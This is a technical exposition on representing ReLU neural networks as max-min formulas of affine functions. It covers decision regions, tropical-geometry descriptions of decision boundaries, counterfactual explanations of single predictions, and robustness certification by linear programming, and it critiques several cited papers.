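Both papers treated it as an open question whether two hidden layers always suffice, but by October 2026 it had been proved that they do. In *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, Zimmermann (2026) credits Brunck and colleagues with a proof for every piecewise-linear function in any dimension, and *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) presents a proof that two hidden layers can exactly simulate every ReLU network. Zimmermann also gives a separate construction for the maximum, which he found by using AI coding tools to search for a proof in the proof assistant Lean. Lean has checked the proof, and together with Wang and Sun's theorem it implies the general result.

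Two hidden layers is also the minimum when there are at least two inputs. Each unit in a network with one hidden layer bends the output along a whole line, by the same amount everywhere on it. The function max{0, x1, x2} bends along three rays that end at the origin, which no sum of such bends can produce.

Zimmermann's formula reduces depth but greatly increases width. For the maximum of eight numbers, it gives 37 units in the first hidden layer and 496,868,850 in the second, whereas the binary tree uses 21 units in three layers. The known lower bound on width, due to Safran, is only quadratic in the number of inputs, so much narrower two-layer networks may exist. Averkov and colleagues also proved that if the weights are finite decimals, the maximum of ten or more numbers needs at least three hidden layers. Floating-point numbers are all finite decimals, so a computer that stores weights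 this way can only approximate a two-layer network for the maximum of ten numbers.

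## Reading decision regions and boundaries from the formula

The max-min form shows which inputs a single-output classifier assigns to the positive class, because the signs of the literals at an input determine the sign of the whole formula.

### A union of polyhedra

A maximum is positive when at least one of its arguments is positive, and a minimum is positive when all of them are. Take a max-min form

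f(x) = max over i of min over j in Si of gj(x).

Then f(x) > 0 exactly when all the literals of at least one term are positive at x. Each condition gj(x) > 0 picks out a half-space, the part of the input space on one side of a hyperplane. The half-spaces of one term intersect in a convex polyhedron (possibly empty or infinite), so the positive region is a union of convex polyhedra, one per term:

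{f > 0} = union over i of (intersection over j in Si of {gj > 0}).

In a min-max form, f(x) > 0 exactly when every term has at least one positive literal, so the positive region is an intersection of unions of half-spaces. The negative region is a union of convex polyhedra, one per term, because f(x) < 0 exactly when all the literals of some term are negative.

In the formula h = max{min{g1, g2}, min{g3, g4}}, the first term is positive where x1 > −1 and x2 < x1 + 1. The second is positive where x2 < 1, because g4 = 1 adds no condition. The positive region is therefore

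{x1 > −1 and x2 < x1 + 1} ∪ {x2 < 1}.

The min-max form, min{max{g1, g3}, max{g2, g4}}, gives a shorter description. Since max{g2, g4} is always positive, h > 0 exactly when g1 > 0 or g3 > 0. The negative region is the wedge where x2 > x1 + 1 and x2 > 1, with its corner at (0, 1).

One class can require far more polyhedra than the other. The function max{min{x1, x2}, …, min{x(2M−1), x(2M)}} from the section on size is 0 at 2^M points and 1/2 halfway between any two of them. If a classifier predicts the positive class where this function exceeds 1/4, M polyhedra describe that class. The negative class requires at least 2^M, because a convex set containing two of the 2^M points also contains their midpoint, which is in the positive class. For M = 20, the negative class requires over a million polyhedra.

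The decision rule needs a convention for inputs where f is exactly 0, and the argument works equally well with ≥ in place of >. The choice matters when f is 0 on a whole region. For example, the tent function max{0, min{x, 2 − x}} is positive only between 0 and 2, but it is at least 0 everywhere.

### The boundary, and what the region does not need

At a boundary point, f is 0, and f always equals one of its pieces. The boundary therefore lies on the hyperplanes where the pieces are zero, but it includes points from a piece's hyperplane only where f equals that piece.

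| Piece of h | Positive where | h equals it where | Part of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 = 1 + x1 − x2 | x2 < x1 + 1 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | x2 = x1 + 1 for x1 ≥ 0 |
| g2 = 1 + x1 | x1 > −1 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | none |
| g3 = 1 − x2 | x2 < 1 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | x2 = 1 for x1 ≤ 0 |
| g4 = 1 | everywhere | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | none |

The boundary of h is a line with one bend, at (0, 1). Given a list of linear regions, solving two linear programmes per region shows which pieces contribute to the boundary. One computes the largest value of the region's piece within that region, and the other computes the smallest. If the largest is positive and the smallest is negative, the boundary crosses the region. A boundary that runs along the border between two regions needs a separate check.

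The boundary can also be found from the polyhedra alone, since it consists of the parts of their faces that no other polyhedron covers. The first polyhedron for h is a wedge with its corner at (−1, 0). One of its sides runs down the line x1 = −1 and lies inside the half-plane x2 < 1, so it is not part of the boundary. The half-plane also covers the part of the wedge's other side between x1 = −1 and x1 = 0.

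The literal g2 is therefore needed to represent the function but not the region. Dropping it from the first term changes the value at (0, −5) from 1 to 6, but both numbers are positive. The literal g4 can also be dropped, leaving max{g1, g3}, which has two pieces instead of four and the same sign as h everywhere.

The earlier linear programme for redundant literals needs only one change, which is to fix the threshold s at 0. With the shortened term S = {g1} and the min-max term V = {g2, g4}, the programme is infeasible because it requires g4 ≤ 0 but g4 = 1, so g2 can be left out of S.

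Removing whole terms is harder. A term can be removed without changing the region if the other polyhedra together cover its polyhedron. Checking this includes deciding whether an OR of ANDs is always true, which is coNP-complete, because the half-spaces xi ≥ 1/2 and xi ≤ 1/2 can represent a Boolean variable and its negation.

Even a fully simplified list is not unique. The half-plane x2 < 1 together with any of the following sets gives exactly the positive region of h:

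- x2 < x1 + 1
- x2 < x1 + 1 and x1 > −1
- x2 < x1 + 1 and x1 > 0

Another option is to list the positive part of each linear region separately. For h this gives four polyhedra that do not overlap, but their descriptions include the borders between quadrants, which are irrelevant to the classification. Rules read off such a list are correct, but they are not the only correct rules for the network.

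### Overlaps, convexity and separate parts

The two polyhedra for h overlap wherever both terms are positive, for example at (0, 0), where all four pieces equal 1. At (−0.5, 0.2) the terms equal 0.3 and 0.8. Either value is enough to put the input in the positive class, but h equals the larger one, 0.8. A term's polyhedron is therefore not a linear region, and it may extend across many of them.

Some of the polyhedra must overlap if the positive region is connected and no single polyhedron covers it. With strict inequalities the polyhedra are open sets, and a connected set cannot be a union of two or more nonempty open sets that don't overlap. The positive region therefore has as many connected parts as a graph with one node for each term whose polyhedron is nonempty and an edge between any two nodes whose polyhedra overlap. A linear programme can test each pair of terms by maximising t subject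 to every literal in both terms being at least t. The polyhedra overlap if t can be positive.

The number of terms M is therefore an upper limit on the number of parts. If M = 1, the region is convex. Otherwise, we can infer little more about the region from M, because M depends on the function at every threshold and the region depends on only one. The repeated tent map T^20 needs 524,288 terms, and adding a constant does not change that number. The positive region of T^20 − 1/2 consists of 524,288 separate intervals, but T^20 + 1 is positive everywhere.

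With two inputs, regions can also have holes. The function T^10(x1) + T^10(x2) exceeds 3/2 on 262,144 separate diamonds in the unit square. It exceeds 1/2 on a single connected region with 261,121 holes, not counting the gaps at the edge of the square. The smallest M is 262,144 in both cases.

A network's architecture limits the shapes that its decision regions and boundary can take. *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar, 2024) collects several earlier results of this kind. If no layer has more units than the network has inputs, the decision regions and the boundary all extend to infinity, as they do for h. A network with a single hidden layer that has one more unit than there are inputs can have at most one bounded part.

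### Several classes

With K classes and scores f1 to fK, the network predicts class k where fk − fl > 0 for every other class l. Each difference has its own max-min form, so the decision region of class k is an intersection of K − 1 unions of polyhedra.

For example, a network with the same two hidden units as h can have the scores f1 = h, f2 = 0 and f3 = ReLU(x1) − 1. Then f1 − f3 = 2 − ReLU(x2), which is positive for x2 < 2, and f3 − f2 is positive for x1 > 1.

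| Class | Conditions | Decision region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h > 0 and x2 < 2 | {x2 < 1} ∪ {x2 < 2 and x2 < x1 + 1} |
| 2 | h < 0 and x1 < 1 | x2 > 1, x2 > x1 + 1 and x1 < 1 |
| 3 | x1 > 1 and x2 > 2 | x1 > 1 and x2 > 2 |

The three regions meet at (1, 2). Beyond that point, classes 1 and 2 still tie along the line x2 = x1 + 1, but class 3 has a higher score. At (3, 4), for example, the scores are 0, 0 and 2. Points where two classes tie are on the decision boundary only if no third class has a higher score there.

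Turning the intersection into a single union can produce many polyhedra, because it requires intersecting one polyhedron from each of the K − 1 unions in every possible combination. With ten classes and five terms per difference, this gives up to 5^9 = 1,953,125 polyhedra for one class, though many may be empty or redundant. Listing linear regions avoids this growth. On a region where all the scores are affine, the inputs that belong to class k form a single polyhedron, so each class needs at most R polyhedra, where R is the number of such regions and may itself be enormous.

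Methods built on max-min formulas often start with one output, and Anderson and colleagues leave vector-valued models to future work.

Decision regions do not determine the scores, because adding the same function to every score changes the scores but not their differences. *Piecewise linear regression and classification* (2021) similarly notes that infinitely many piecewise-linear functions assign inputs to regions in the same way.

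### Separating two sets of points

One can also start from labelled data and ask how many affine functions a max-min formula needs to classify them correctly. Bagirov studied this question in 2005 under the name max-min separability. Two finite sets are max-min separable if some max-min formula is positive at every point of one set and negative at every point of the other. Any two disjoint finite sets are max-min separable. Anderson and colleagues cite the result that separating a set of p points from a set of q points takes at most pq affine functions.

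A short construction proves the bound. For each positive point ai and negative point bj, take the hyperplane halfway between them, and let lij be an affine function that is zero on it and positive on the side of ai. The formula is

max over i of min over j of lij(x).

At ai, all the literals of term i are positive. At bj, the literal lij in each term i is negative. If each hyperplane lies halfway between its two points, term i is positive at the inputs closer to ai than to any negative point. The formula therefore predicts the class of the nearest data point, which makes it a nearest-neighbour classifier.

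The bound is usually far above the minimum. We can choose a direction along which no two data points have the same coordinate, and enclose each positive point between two hyperplanes perpendicular to that direction and very close to the point. This takes only 2p affine functions, which for 100 points in each class is 200 instead of 10,000. But the formula would classify almost every new input as negative, so using few affine functions does not guarantee a sensible boundary.

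Grouping the data is a more reasonable way to reduce the number of affine functions. *On the combinatorics of the 2-class classification problem* (2017) divides each class into groups so that any two groups from opposite classes can be separated by a hyperplane. The same max-min construction then needs one affine function for each such pair. With three groups in one class and four in the other, it needs twelve, however many points the groups contain.

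A single maximum of affine functions may separate two classes under one labelling but not when the labels are swapped. *Warped-Linear Models for Time Series Classification* (2017) explains that the negative region of such a function is always a convex polyhedron. For example, if the points −1 and 1 are positive and 0 is negative, max{x − 1/2, −x − 1/2} separates the classes. No single maximum can separate them after the labels are swapped, because a convex negative region containing −1 and 1 also contains 0. A difference of two maxima works with either labelling. Similarly, max{g1, g3} describes the positive region of h, but no single maximum can describe the positive region after the labels are swapped.

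Finding the smallest number of hyperplanes is NP-hard in general. *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability* examines the case of two hyperplanes, in which one class must lie on the negative side of both. Training methods usually rely on heuristics. The algorithm in *Max-min separability* adds hyperplanes incrementally until the formula separates the two sets to within a chosen tolerance. The paper compares the algorithm with two support vector machine programs on standard datasets.

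### The surface near one point

Listing every polyhedron is impractical for most trained networks, but describing the shape of the decision boundary near one input may be feasible. *Tessellation-Filtering ReLU Neural Networks* (Moser, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2022) describes this local shape with Boolean algebra.

They write the function as a difference of two maxima of affine functions, max{a1, …, ar} − max{b1, …, bs}. Moving the second maximum inside the first gives a min-max form:

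min over j of max over i of (ai − bj).

For h = max{1, 1 + x1} − max{0, x2}, the four differences are exactly the four pieces. For other functions, some differences may not be pieces.

The hyperplanes where ai = bj cut the input space into cells. Each cell gets a code with one bit per hyperplane that records which side the cell lies on. The Hamming distance between two cells is the number of bits in which their codes differ. Fixing some bits selects a convex polyhedron, as a term does.

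Given an input x0 in the class of interest, we can describe every other cell by the set of bits that differ from the code of x0. Close to x0, if flipping a set of bits leaves the input in the class, so does flipping any subset of them. An input there is therefore in the class exactly when one of the few largest such sets contains all its flipped bits. This condition is an OR of ANDs of statements of the form "bit i has not flipped", with none of these statements negated.

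Moser and colleagues prove in their local representation theorem that this formula is exact up to the nearest cell in the class for which some shortest path from x0 leaves the class. They also express the formula as a small ReLU network that sums the flipped bits outside each permitted set and takes the minimum of these sums. The minimum is 0 exactly when the input stays in the class. They call such networks "tessellation-filtering" because the networks add no new hyperplanes to the boundary.

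The boundary of h depends only on the signs of g1 and g3. Both are positive at (0, 0). If one sign flips, h stays positive, and if both flip, h becomes negative, so the formula is "g1 has not flipped or g3 has not flipped". This formula holds on the whole plane.

At (−0.5, 0.8), g1 is −0.3 and g3 is 0.2. Flipping the sign of g3 alone makes h negative, so the local formula for positive h is "g3 has not flipped", which describes the straight part of the boundary at x2 = 1. The formula fails at (1, 1.5), where both signs have flipped. It predicts a negative h there, but h is 0.5. The theorem guarantees the formula only for cells at most one flip from the starting point.

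Moser and colleagues also use the codes to measure how ragged a boundary is, by counting "notches", which are convex groups of cells that form dents in one class or the other. The number of notches depends only on the decision problem, so two networks with the same boundary have the same count even if their numbers of linear regions differ greatly. Counting notches also reveals complexity that counting parts and holes misses. In their main example, they repeatedly compose max{−3x + 1, 0, 3x − 2} with itself and take the region under a rescaled graph. The region always has one part and no holes, but its local complexity grows roughly like 2^k with the number of steps k.

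Their count of the possible local formulas is less reliable. They match the formulas with maximal sets of codes in which no two codes differ by exactly one bit, which gives about 2m · 2^(2^m/4) formulas for m bits. But {00, 11} is such a set, and the permitted set 11 already contains 00, so the match is not one-to-one, and the figure is too high for large m.

Moser and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute the hyperplanes for a whole deep network. They propose using only the top two or three layers and restricting the analysis to the region where the lower layers keep the activation pattern they have at x0. Their algorithm samples inputs near x0 and gives a lower bound on the local complexity. The paper demonstrates the algorithm on constructed functions rather than trained networks.

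### Boundaries in tropical geometry

Tropical geometry replaces addition with the maximum and multiplication with ordinary addition. A tropical polynomial is then a maximum of affine functions, and a tropical rational function is a difference of two such maxima. A tropical hypersurface is the set of kinks of a tropical polynomial, where at least two of its affine functions tie for the maximum. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim first related the decision boundaries of ReLU networks to tropical hypersurfaces in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

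Write a classifier as f = U − V, where U and V are maxima of affine functions, and let W = max{U, V}. At a boundary point U = V, so a function from U and a function from V tie for the maximum in W. The boundary therefore lies within the kinks of W. Brandenburg and colleagues identify it as the kinks between a function from U and a function from V.

For h, U = max{1, 1 + x1} and V = max{0, x2}. The constant 0 is never the largest of the four functions, and the other three give W three kinks, all starting at (0, 1).

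| Kink of W | Tied functions | Part of the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x2 ≤ 1 | 1 and 1 + x1, both from U | no |
| x2 = 1, x1 ≤ 0 | 1 from U and x2 from V | yes |
| x2 = x1 + 1, x1 ≥ 0 | 1 + x1 from U and x2 from V | yes |

The same information appears in the triangle formed by plotting the slopes of the three functions, which has corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each kink is perpendicular to the edge that joins the slopes of the two functions that tie there. The two edges that join the slope of a function from U to the slope of a function from V correspond to the two parts of the boundary.

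In *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) construct this polygon, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, from the weights of a network with one hidden layer and two outputs, and prove that it is the convex hull of two zonotopes. A zonotope is a sum of line segments (a parallelogram is the sum of two), and each hidden unit contributes one segment to each zonotope. With two inputs and 50 hidden units, a zonotope has at most 100 corners, although the units have 2^50 on/off patterns. If the network has no biases, the polygon gives the directions of the possible boundary segments. Adding biases makes the segments' positions also depend on the constants in the affine functions.

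Their theorem, that the boundary lies within the kinks of W, is correct. But the proof includes a stronger claim that is false, that these kinks consist of the boundary and all the kinks of U and V. In the example of h, U has a kink all along x1 = 0, but W has no kink on the part of that line above x2 = 1, where V is larger.

Alfarra and colleagues handle several classes one pair at a time, which they say takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. They reduce the work by writing each pair's zonotope as the sum of one zonotope for each class. They also use the polytope to prune networks, and report removing 90% of the weights from the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 with little loss of accuracy. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it doesn't exactly describe the boundaries of these deeper networks.

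*Tropical Polynomial Division* (Kordonis and Maragos, 2025) cites six papers that use the tropical account to count linear regions or describe boundaries. *From Universal Approximation Theorem to Tropical Geometry of Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2025) restates the boundary as the set where U = V. It also places this set within the kinks of U and V taken separately, which is wrong for h because those kinks lie on the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, and the boundary follows neither. Brandenburg and colleagues study how the boundary changes with the parameters of U and V. The parameter settings that make at most a given number of errors form one connected set for a linear classifier on linearly separable data, but they can form several disconnected sets for piecewise-linear classifiers.

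The boundary is clearly easier to find from the tropical form. A pair ai and bj contributes a face exactly when the two are equal at some input where they exceed all the other functions, so solving one linear programme per pair finds every face. With only a max-min form, one has to work out which faces other polyhedra cover. The tropical form also shows how the boundary depends on the weights, at least for one hidden layer, whereas this dependence is hard to see in the max-min form because the weights are inside its literals.

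The max-min form can be much shorter, however. A difference of two maxima, with r functions in the first and s in the second, always gives a max-min form with r terms of s literals each:

max over i of min over j of (ai − bj).

The reverse conversion can make the formula exponentially larger. The difference U − V describes the negative region as a union of s polyhedra, one for each function in V. For the function with M pairs of inputs from the start of this section, the negative region is a union of no fewer than 2^M polyhedra, so V must contain at least 2^M affine functions. For M = 20, the max-min form has 40 literals, but V has more than a million functions.

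The tropical form also becomes large in practice for deep networks. Brandenburg and colleagues give a general construction that allows up to 2^210 functions in V for a network with two hidden layers of ten units and a ReLU output, even though the network has only 21 ReLU units and its function therefore has at most 2^21 pieces. They note that the construction is far from minimal for most individual networks.

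## Explaining a single prediction

Decision regions describe how a classifier treats every input, but a person affected by a decision usually wants to know about just one. For that input, the max-min form shows which affine function produces the output and which inequalities would have to fail for the class to change.

### From the values of the literals to a reason

At (−1, 2) the example network h gives −1. Suppose that it assigns the positive class to outputs of at least 0.

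| Term of h | Values of its literals | Value of the term | The term is non-negative when |
|---|---|---|---|
| min{g1, g2} | −2 and 0 | −2 | x2 ≤ x1 + 1 and x1 ≥ −1 |
| min{g3, g4} | −1 and 1 | −1 | x2 ≤ 1 |

The second term is the largest, and g3 is the smallest function within it, so the active piece is g3 = 1 − x2. Its coefficients are the exact local weights, 0 for x1 and −1 for x2. Lowering x2 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and a small change in x1 doesn't affect the output.

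The output is negative because each term has a negative literal, g1 in the first and g3 in the second. It stays negative as long as both literals do, that is, while x2 > x1 + 1 and x2 > 1. For a positive class, one term whose literals are all positive is enough. At (3, 2), for example, g1 = 2 and g2 = 4, so the output is positive whatever the values of g3 and g4.

A plain list of regions gives the same local weights. It places (−1, 2) in the quadrant x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0 and attaches the piece 1 − x2. That entry shows that h is negative when x1 ≤ 0 and x2 > 1, but this condition does not cover (0.5, 2), where h is also negative. The reason from the formula covers both points. The full list contains enough information to find that reason, but only by computing how the pieces combine, which amounts to building the formula.

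Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use a network's regions to explain the actions of control policies it has learned by trial and error. To answer a "why" question, their algorithm takes the inequalities for the input's region, adds the condition that the chosen action has the highest score, and uses linear programmes to remove every inequality that follows from the others. For h at (−1, 2), this again gives "x1 ≤ 0 and x2 > 1". They call the result a minimally complete explanation, but it is minimal only as a description of one part of one region. The weaker condition x2 > x1 + 1 could replace x1 ≤ 0 without changing the class.

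### The smallest change that alters the answer

A rejected loan applicant might ask what would have led to approval. For a max-min classifier this question has an exact answer. The inputs with f ≥ 0 form a union of polyhedra, one per term, so the nearest such input is the nearest point of the nearest polyhedron. For each term Si, one solves

minimise ‖z − x‖² subject to gj(z) ≥ 0 for every j in Si,

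and keeps the closest of the results. Each of these is a convex programme, and there are M of them. If distance means the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change, they become linear programmes. Extra linear constraints can keep an input within its allowed range, or fix one that the applicant cannot change, such as age.

For h at (−1, 2), the nearest point of {x2 ≤ 1} is (−1, 1), at distance 1. The nearest point of the other polyhedron is (0, 1), at distance √2, or about 1.41. The answer is therefore (−1, 1), where h is 0. A program could have skipped the second calculation. At (−1, 2), g1 is −2 and its coefficient vector has length √2, so reaching g1 ≥ 0 alone takes a step of at least 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, which is more than 1.

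The local weights can be a poor guide to this change. At (−0.5, 3) the active piece is again 1 − x2, which gives x1 a weight of 0. This piece reaches zero when x2 is lowered from 3 to 1, a step of length 2. But the nearest point with a non-negative output is (0.75, 1.75), about 1.77 away, which requires raising x1 by 1.25 and lowering x2 by the same amount. x1 accounts for half of the best change despite its zero local weight, because the other term becomes active once x1 is positive.

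To turn a non-negative output negative, one uses the min-max form instead, since its terms give the polyhedra of the negative region. (Strictly, the projection lands on the boundary, so the output is 0 there and the input has to go slightly further.)

The same calculation works from a list of regions, but it needs one programme per region instead of one per term, which for h means four programmes instead of two. Woods and colleagues describe PICE, a method by Villani and colleagues that uses the complete list of regions to find exact counterfactuals (changed inputs that get a different class). Since a complete list is rarely feasible, PICE also has a faster version that is not exact but gives a lower bound on the probability that the explanation is accurate. Woods and colleagues avoid the full list by starting from the input's own region and moving to neighbouring regions, one flipped ReLU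 unit at a time, until they reach one that contains the other class. This takes less computation, but the region reached with the fewest flips may not contain the nearest counterfactual.

### Evidence from experiments with regions

The published experiments that explain predictions through affine pieces all appear to use regions. None of the studies below builds a max-min formula, so their results are evidence about the local weights, but not about terms or the reasons that terms provide.

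Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, introduced OpenBox, which runs the training data through the network, records each activation pattern that occurs, and stores the affine classifier for the corresponding input region. They tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, using two pairs of classes, ankle boots against bags and coats against pullovers. The networks had 784 pixel inputs and only ten hidden units.

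Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which perturbs an input at random and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. On 600 test images per task, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, as its construction guarantees. LIME's local models were somewhat inaccurate for boots and bags and very inaccurate for coats and pullovers. Chu and colleagues also set the pixels that each method weighted most heavily to zero, and removing OpenBox's pixels changed the predictions more than removing LIME's. This result is better evidence than the exact match because it tests whether the weights identify inputs that matter.

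In a larger and more recent study, Barua and colleagues tested Re3, their method of computing a single input's affine piece, on networks with one hidden layer of 8 units, two layers of 8 and 4, and three layers of 16, 8 and 4. They trained the networks on 80% of each of five tabular datasets: iris flowers, wheat seeds, phone motion sensors, a US health survey used to predict diabetes, and spam and non-spam emails. They compared the results with LIME and with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from cooperative game theory.

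The table gives the number of regions that each network's training data occupied. The last two columns show how consistent the feature rankings from LIME and SHAP were across 50 runs on the same 15 test inputs, each with a different random seed (1 means identical rankings).

| Data | Inputs | Regions, 8 units | Regions, 8–4 | Regions, 16–8–4 | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 12 | 17 | 35 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
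| Seeds | 7 | 26 | 33 | 52 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Phone sensors | 6 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Spam | 57 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Re3 uses no random numbers, so it was guaranteed to score 1 everywhere. LIME's score of 0.09 on the spam data is still striking, because it means two runs on the same email gave almost unrelated rankings.

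Re3's overall rankings mostly agreed with those of LIME and SHAP. On the iris data, all three methods ranked petal width and petal length above the sepal measurements, as botanists would expect. On the spam data, the rank correlation with LIME was only between 0.48 and 0.61. Agreement or disagreement with these methods is weak evidence about Re3, because LIME and SHAP are approximations and measure somewhat different things from local weights. The paper also reports that the top-ranked features have significantly higher importance than the bottom-ranked ones, but ranking features by importance almost guarantees this.

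Two of the paper's claims to exactness need qualifying. Re3 is exact for the class scores, but its contributions to the predicted probability are only first-order approximations, because it uses the slope of the softmax function to convert the scores. The paper also measures how far an input can move before it reaches the edge of its region and its weights stop applying. For the iris data, it gives a median distance of 0.145 with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three, in standardised units. The formula for this distance divides a unit's value by the size of that unit's own weights, so for units after the first hidden layer it measures distance in the previous layer's outputs, not in the network's inputs. Dividing by the size of the unit's combined weights on the original inputs would give the right distance.

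Neither Chu and colleagues nor Barua and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people. Woods and colleagues state that explanations of this kind need to be tested with real users. No one appears to have published a user study of explanations from a max-min form.

### Jumps between regions

Exact local weights can change abruptly, which is a common complaint about them. The weight of x1 in h is 0 at (−0.01, 2) and 1 at (0.01, 2), although the outputs are −1 and −0.99. Two nearly identical applicants could therefore get quite different explanations. In the experiments by Chu and colleagues, an image and its nearest neighbour had identical weights in only about half the cases, though LIME did worse. The stability test in Barua and colleagues' study doesn't address this problem, because it repeats the same input.

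The network behaves differently on the two sides, and a smoother explanation would hide this. Showing the difference seems right for someone debugging the network, but less helpful for the applicants. The formula is more useful to them because the reason for the class, x2 > x1 + 1 and x2 > 1, is the same at both points, even though the active term also switches between them.

How much the jumps matter depends on how finely the network divides its data. Chu and colleagues trained a version of their coat-and-pullover network with non-negative, sparse weights, in which one region held more than 98% of the training images. In Barua and colleagues' three-layer network for the phone sensors, the largest region held under 4% of the test inputs. In their three-layer spam network, 235 of the 507 regions with test emails had no training emails, so a list compiled from the training data would have omitted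 those regions.

### Several correct reasons for one answer

Equivalent formulas can give different explanations of the same prediction. At (0.5, 1.2), h is 0.3, so the point is in the positive region. That region has several equally correct descriptions, as shown in the discussion of decision regions. With one, the reason for the prediction is "x2 < x1 + 1"; with another, it is "x2 < x1 + 1 and x1 > 0". A reader of the second could wrongly conclude that x1 has to stay positive for h to stay positive.

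A single prediction can have several explanations even before the network is written as a formula. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds a piecewise-linear explanation from a chosen subset of hidden units, so the explanation of a single input depends on the subset. The paper presents this as a strength and includes an algorithm for selecting subsets whose explanations are consistent with the output. OpenBox has a related problem because it explains a class by the weights of that class's score, and different scores can give the same predictions. Both the differences between two classes' weights and Re3's probability contributions avoid this problem.

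The best reply to the objection is to report the output, the active piece and the smallest input change that changes the class. These are properties of the function, so every correct formula gives the same ones (apart from ties). An explanation that uses the winning term or the list of inequalities, which depend on the choice of formula, should present them as one sufficient reason among several.

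### Long formulas and inputs without names

In 2025, Preto and Finger described region lists, max-min forms and logical formulas as possible paths to interpretability. In their 2026 paper, they conceded that people may not be able to interpret logical formulas, especially large ones. The same surely applies to a max-min formula with thousands of terms. Woods and colleagues point out more generally that an explanation with thousands of steps may be complete and still be of little use to anyone.

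A person can understand one prediction without reading the whole formula. One term is enough to explain a positive output. A negative output initially needs one inequality for every term, but linear programmes can remove those that follow from the rest. For a negative output of the classifier T^20 − 1/2, where T^20 is the repeated tent map, they reduce 524,288 inequalities to at most two. But the function max{min{x1, x2}, …, min{x39, x40}} is below 1/4 only if each of its 20 pairs has a coordinate below 1/4, and none of these 20 conditions can be removed because none follows from the others. A computer also still has to build and store the whole formula, which often grows too large for this.

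Even short reasons can be unreadable if the inputs have no individual meaning. A botanist can interpret "petal width is above 1.7 cm", but nobody can interpret an inequality with 784 pixel coefficients. The smallest change to an image that would change its class is also likely to be a faint pattern spread over many pixels, which looks like noise. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their more accurate network had cluttered weights on coats and pullovers. Their version with non-negative, sparse weights highlighted collars and shoulders instead, with almost the same test accuracy (86.7% against 86.8%).

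Another option is to explain the network in terms of learned features. When Barua and colleagues gave their networks raw pixels from MNIST, almost every image had its own region, with 9,921 to 9,996 regions in all. Passing the images through convolutional layers first and analysing only the later layers reduced the number of regions by 50 to 67%. The affine weights then apply to 128 learned features, which have no names either.

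Grouping pixels into shapes may be more promising. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which uses neither a region list nor a max-min form, assigns importance to geometric shapes in an image. In a study with 43 participants and 976 trials, people tried to identify an object after seeing only the parts of the image that an explanation had selected. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map, but they chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials. An explanation of a network should help people predict what the network would do with a different image, which is harder than recognising an object from selected parts.

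## Proving bounds and robustness by convex optimisation

Finding the nearest input with a different class also gives a guarantee, because every closer input has the same class as the original. Often the set of possible inputs is known in advance. For example, an attacker may alter each pixel of an image by at most ε, or a speed sensor may have a known maximum error. Robustness certification means proving that a classifier assigns the same class to every input in the set.

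Let X be this set, which we assume is convex, and let non-negative outputs of f denote the positive class. We want the minimum of f on X. If it is at least 0, every input in X is assigned to the positive class. If it is negative, the input where it occurs is a successful attack. A local search that moves downhill from a starting point can find attacks, but it can't prove there are none, because f is neither convex nor concave and the search may stop at a local minimum that is not the global one.

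### The easy side of each form

Suppose that f is in min-max form, f = min{v1, …, vM}, where each term vi is a maximum of affine functions. The order of two minimisations doesn't matter, so

lowest value of f on X = min over i of (lowest value of vi on X).

Each vi is convex. Finding its lowest value is a convex programme:

minimise t subject to x in X and a·x + b ≤ t for every literal a·x + b in vi.

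If X is a polyhedron, such as a box, this is a linear programme with n + 1 variables. Solving M of them gives the exact minimum of f. The max-min form gives the exact maximum in the same way, because each of its terms is concave and therefore easy to maximise.

For the example network h, let X be the box where x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 lies between 0 and 2.

| Bound | Term | Best value on X | Reached at |
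|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | max{g1, g3} | −1 | (0, 2) |
| Lowest | max{g2, g4} | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Highest | min{g1, g2} | 2 | (1, 0) |
| Highest | min{g3, g4} | 1 | (0, 0) |

The lowest value of h on X is therefore −1 and the highest is 2. A cruder method uses only the steepest slope. If each input moves by at most 1, no piece of h changes by more than 2. Since h is 0 at (0, 1), the centre of the box, this gives bounds of −2 and 2.

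Certifying the positive class takes less work than finding the lowest value. A term can't be negative on X if one of its literals never is, and checking a single literal on a box needs only arithmetic. If each input can move by up to ε from x̄, the lowest value of a·x + b is

a·x̄ + b − ε(|a1| + … + |an|).

The term max{g2, g4} passes this check immediately, since g4 = 1. The remaining programmes do not depend on each other, so a computer can run them in parallel and stop as soon as one gives a negative value.

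### Why the opposite side is hard

Minimising the max-min form requires an input where every term is low. A term is low when at least one of its literals is low, so the search must choose one literal from each term. M terms of K literals each give K^M choices, and each choice has its own linear programme. There are only four choices for h, but about 4 × 10^17 for 15 terms of 15 literals.

Logic has the same asymmetry. It is easy to check whether an OR of ANDs (disjunctive form) can be true, because one AND without a contradiction is enough. Checking whether it is always true is coNP-complete, since different ANDs may cover different cases. For an AND of ORs, checking whether it is always true is easy, because each OR must always be true by itself. Proving f ≥ 0 on all of X corresponds to checking that a formula is always true, so it is easy in min-max form and hard in max-min form.

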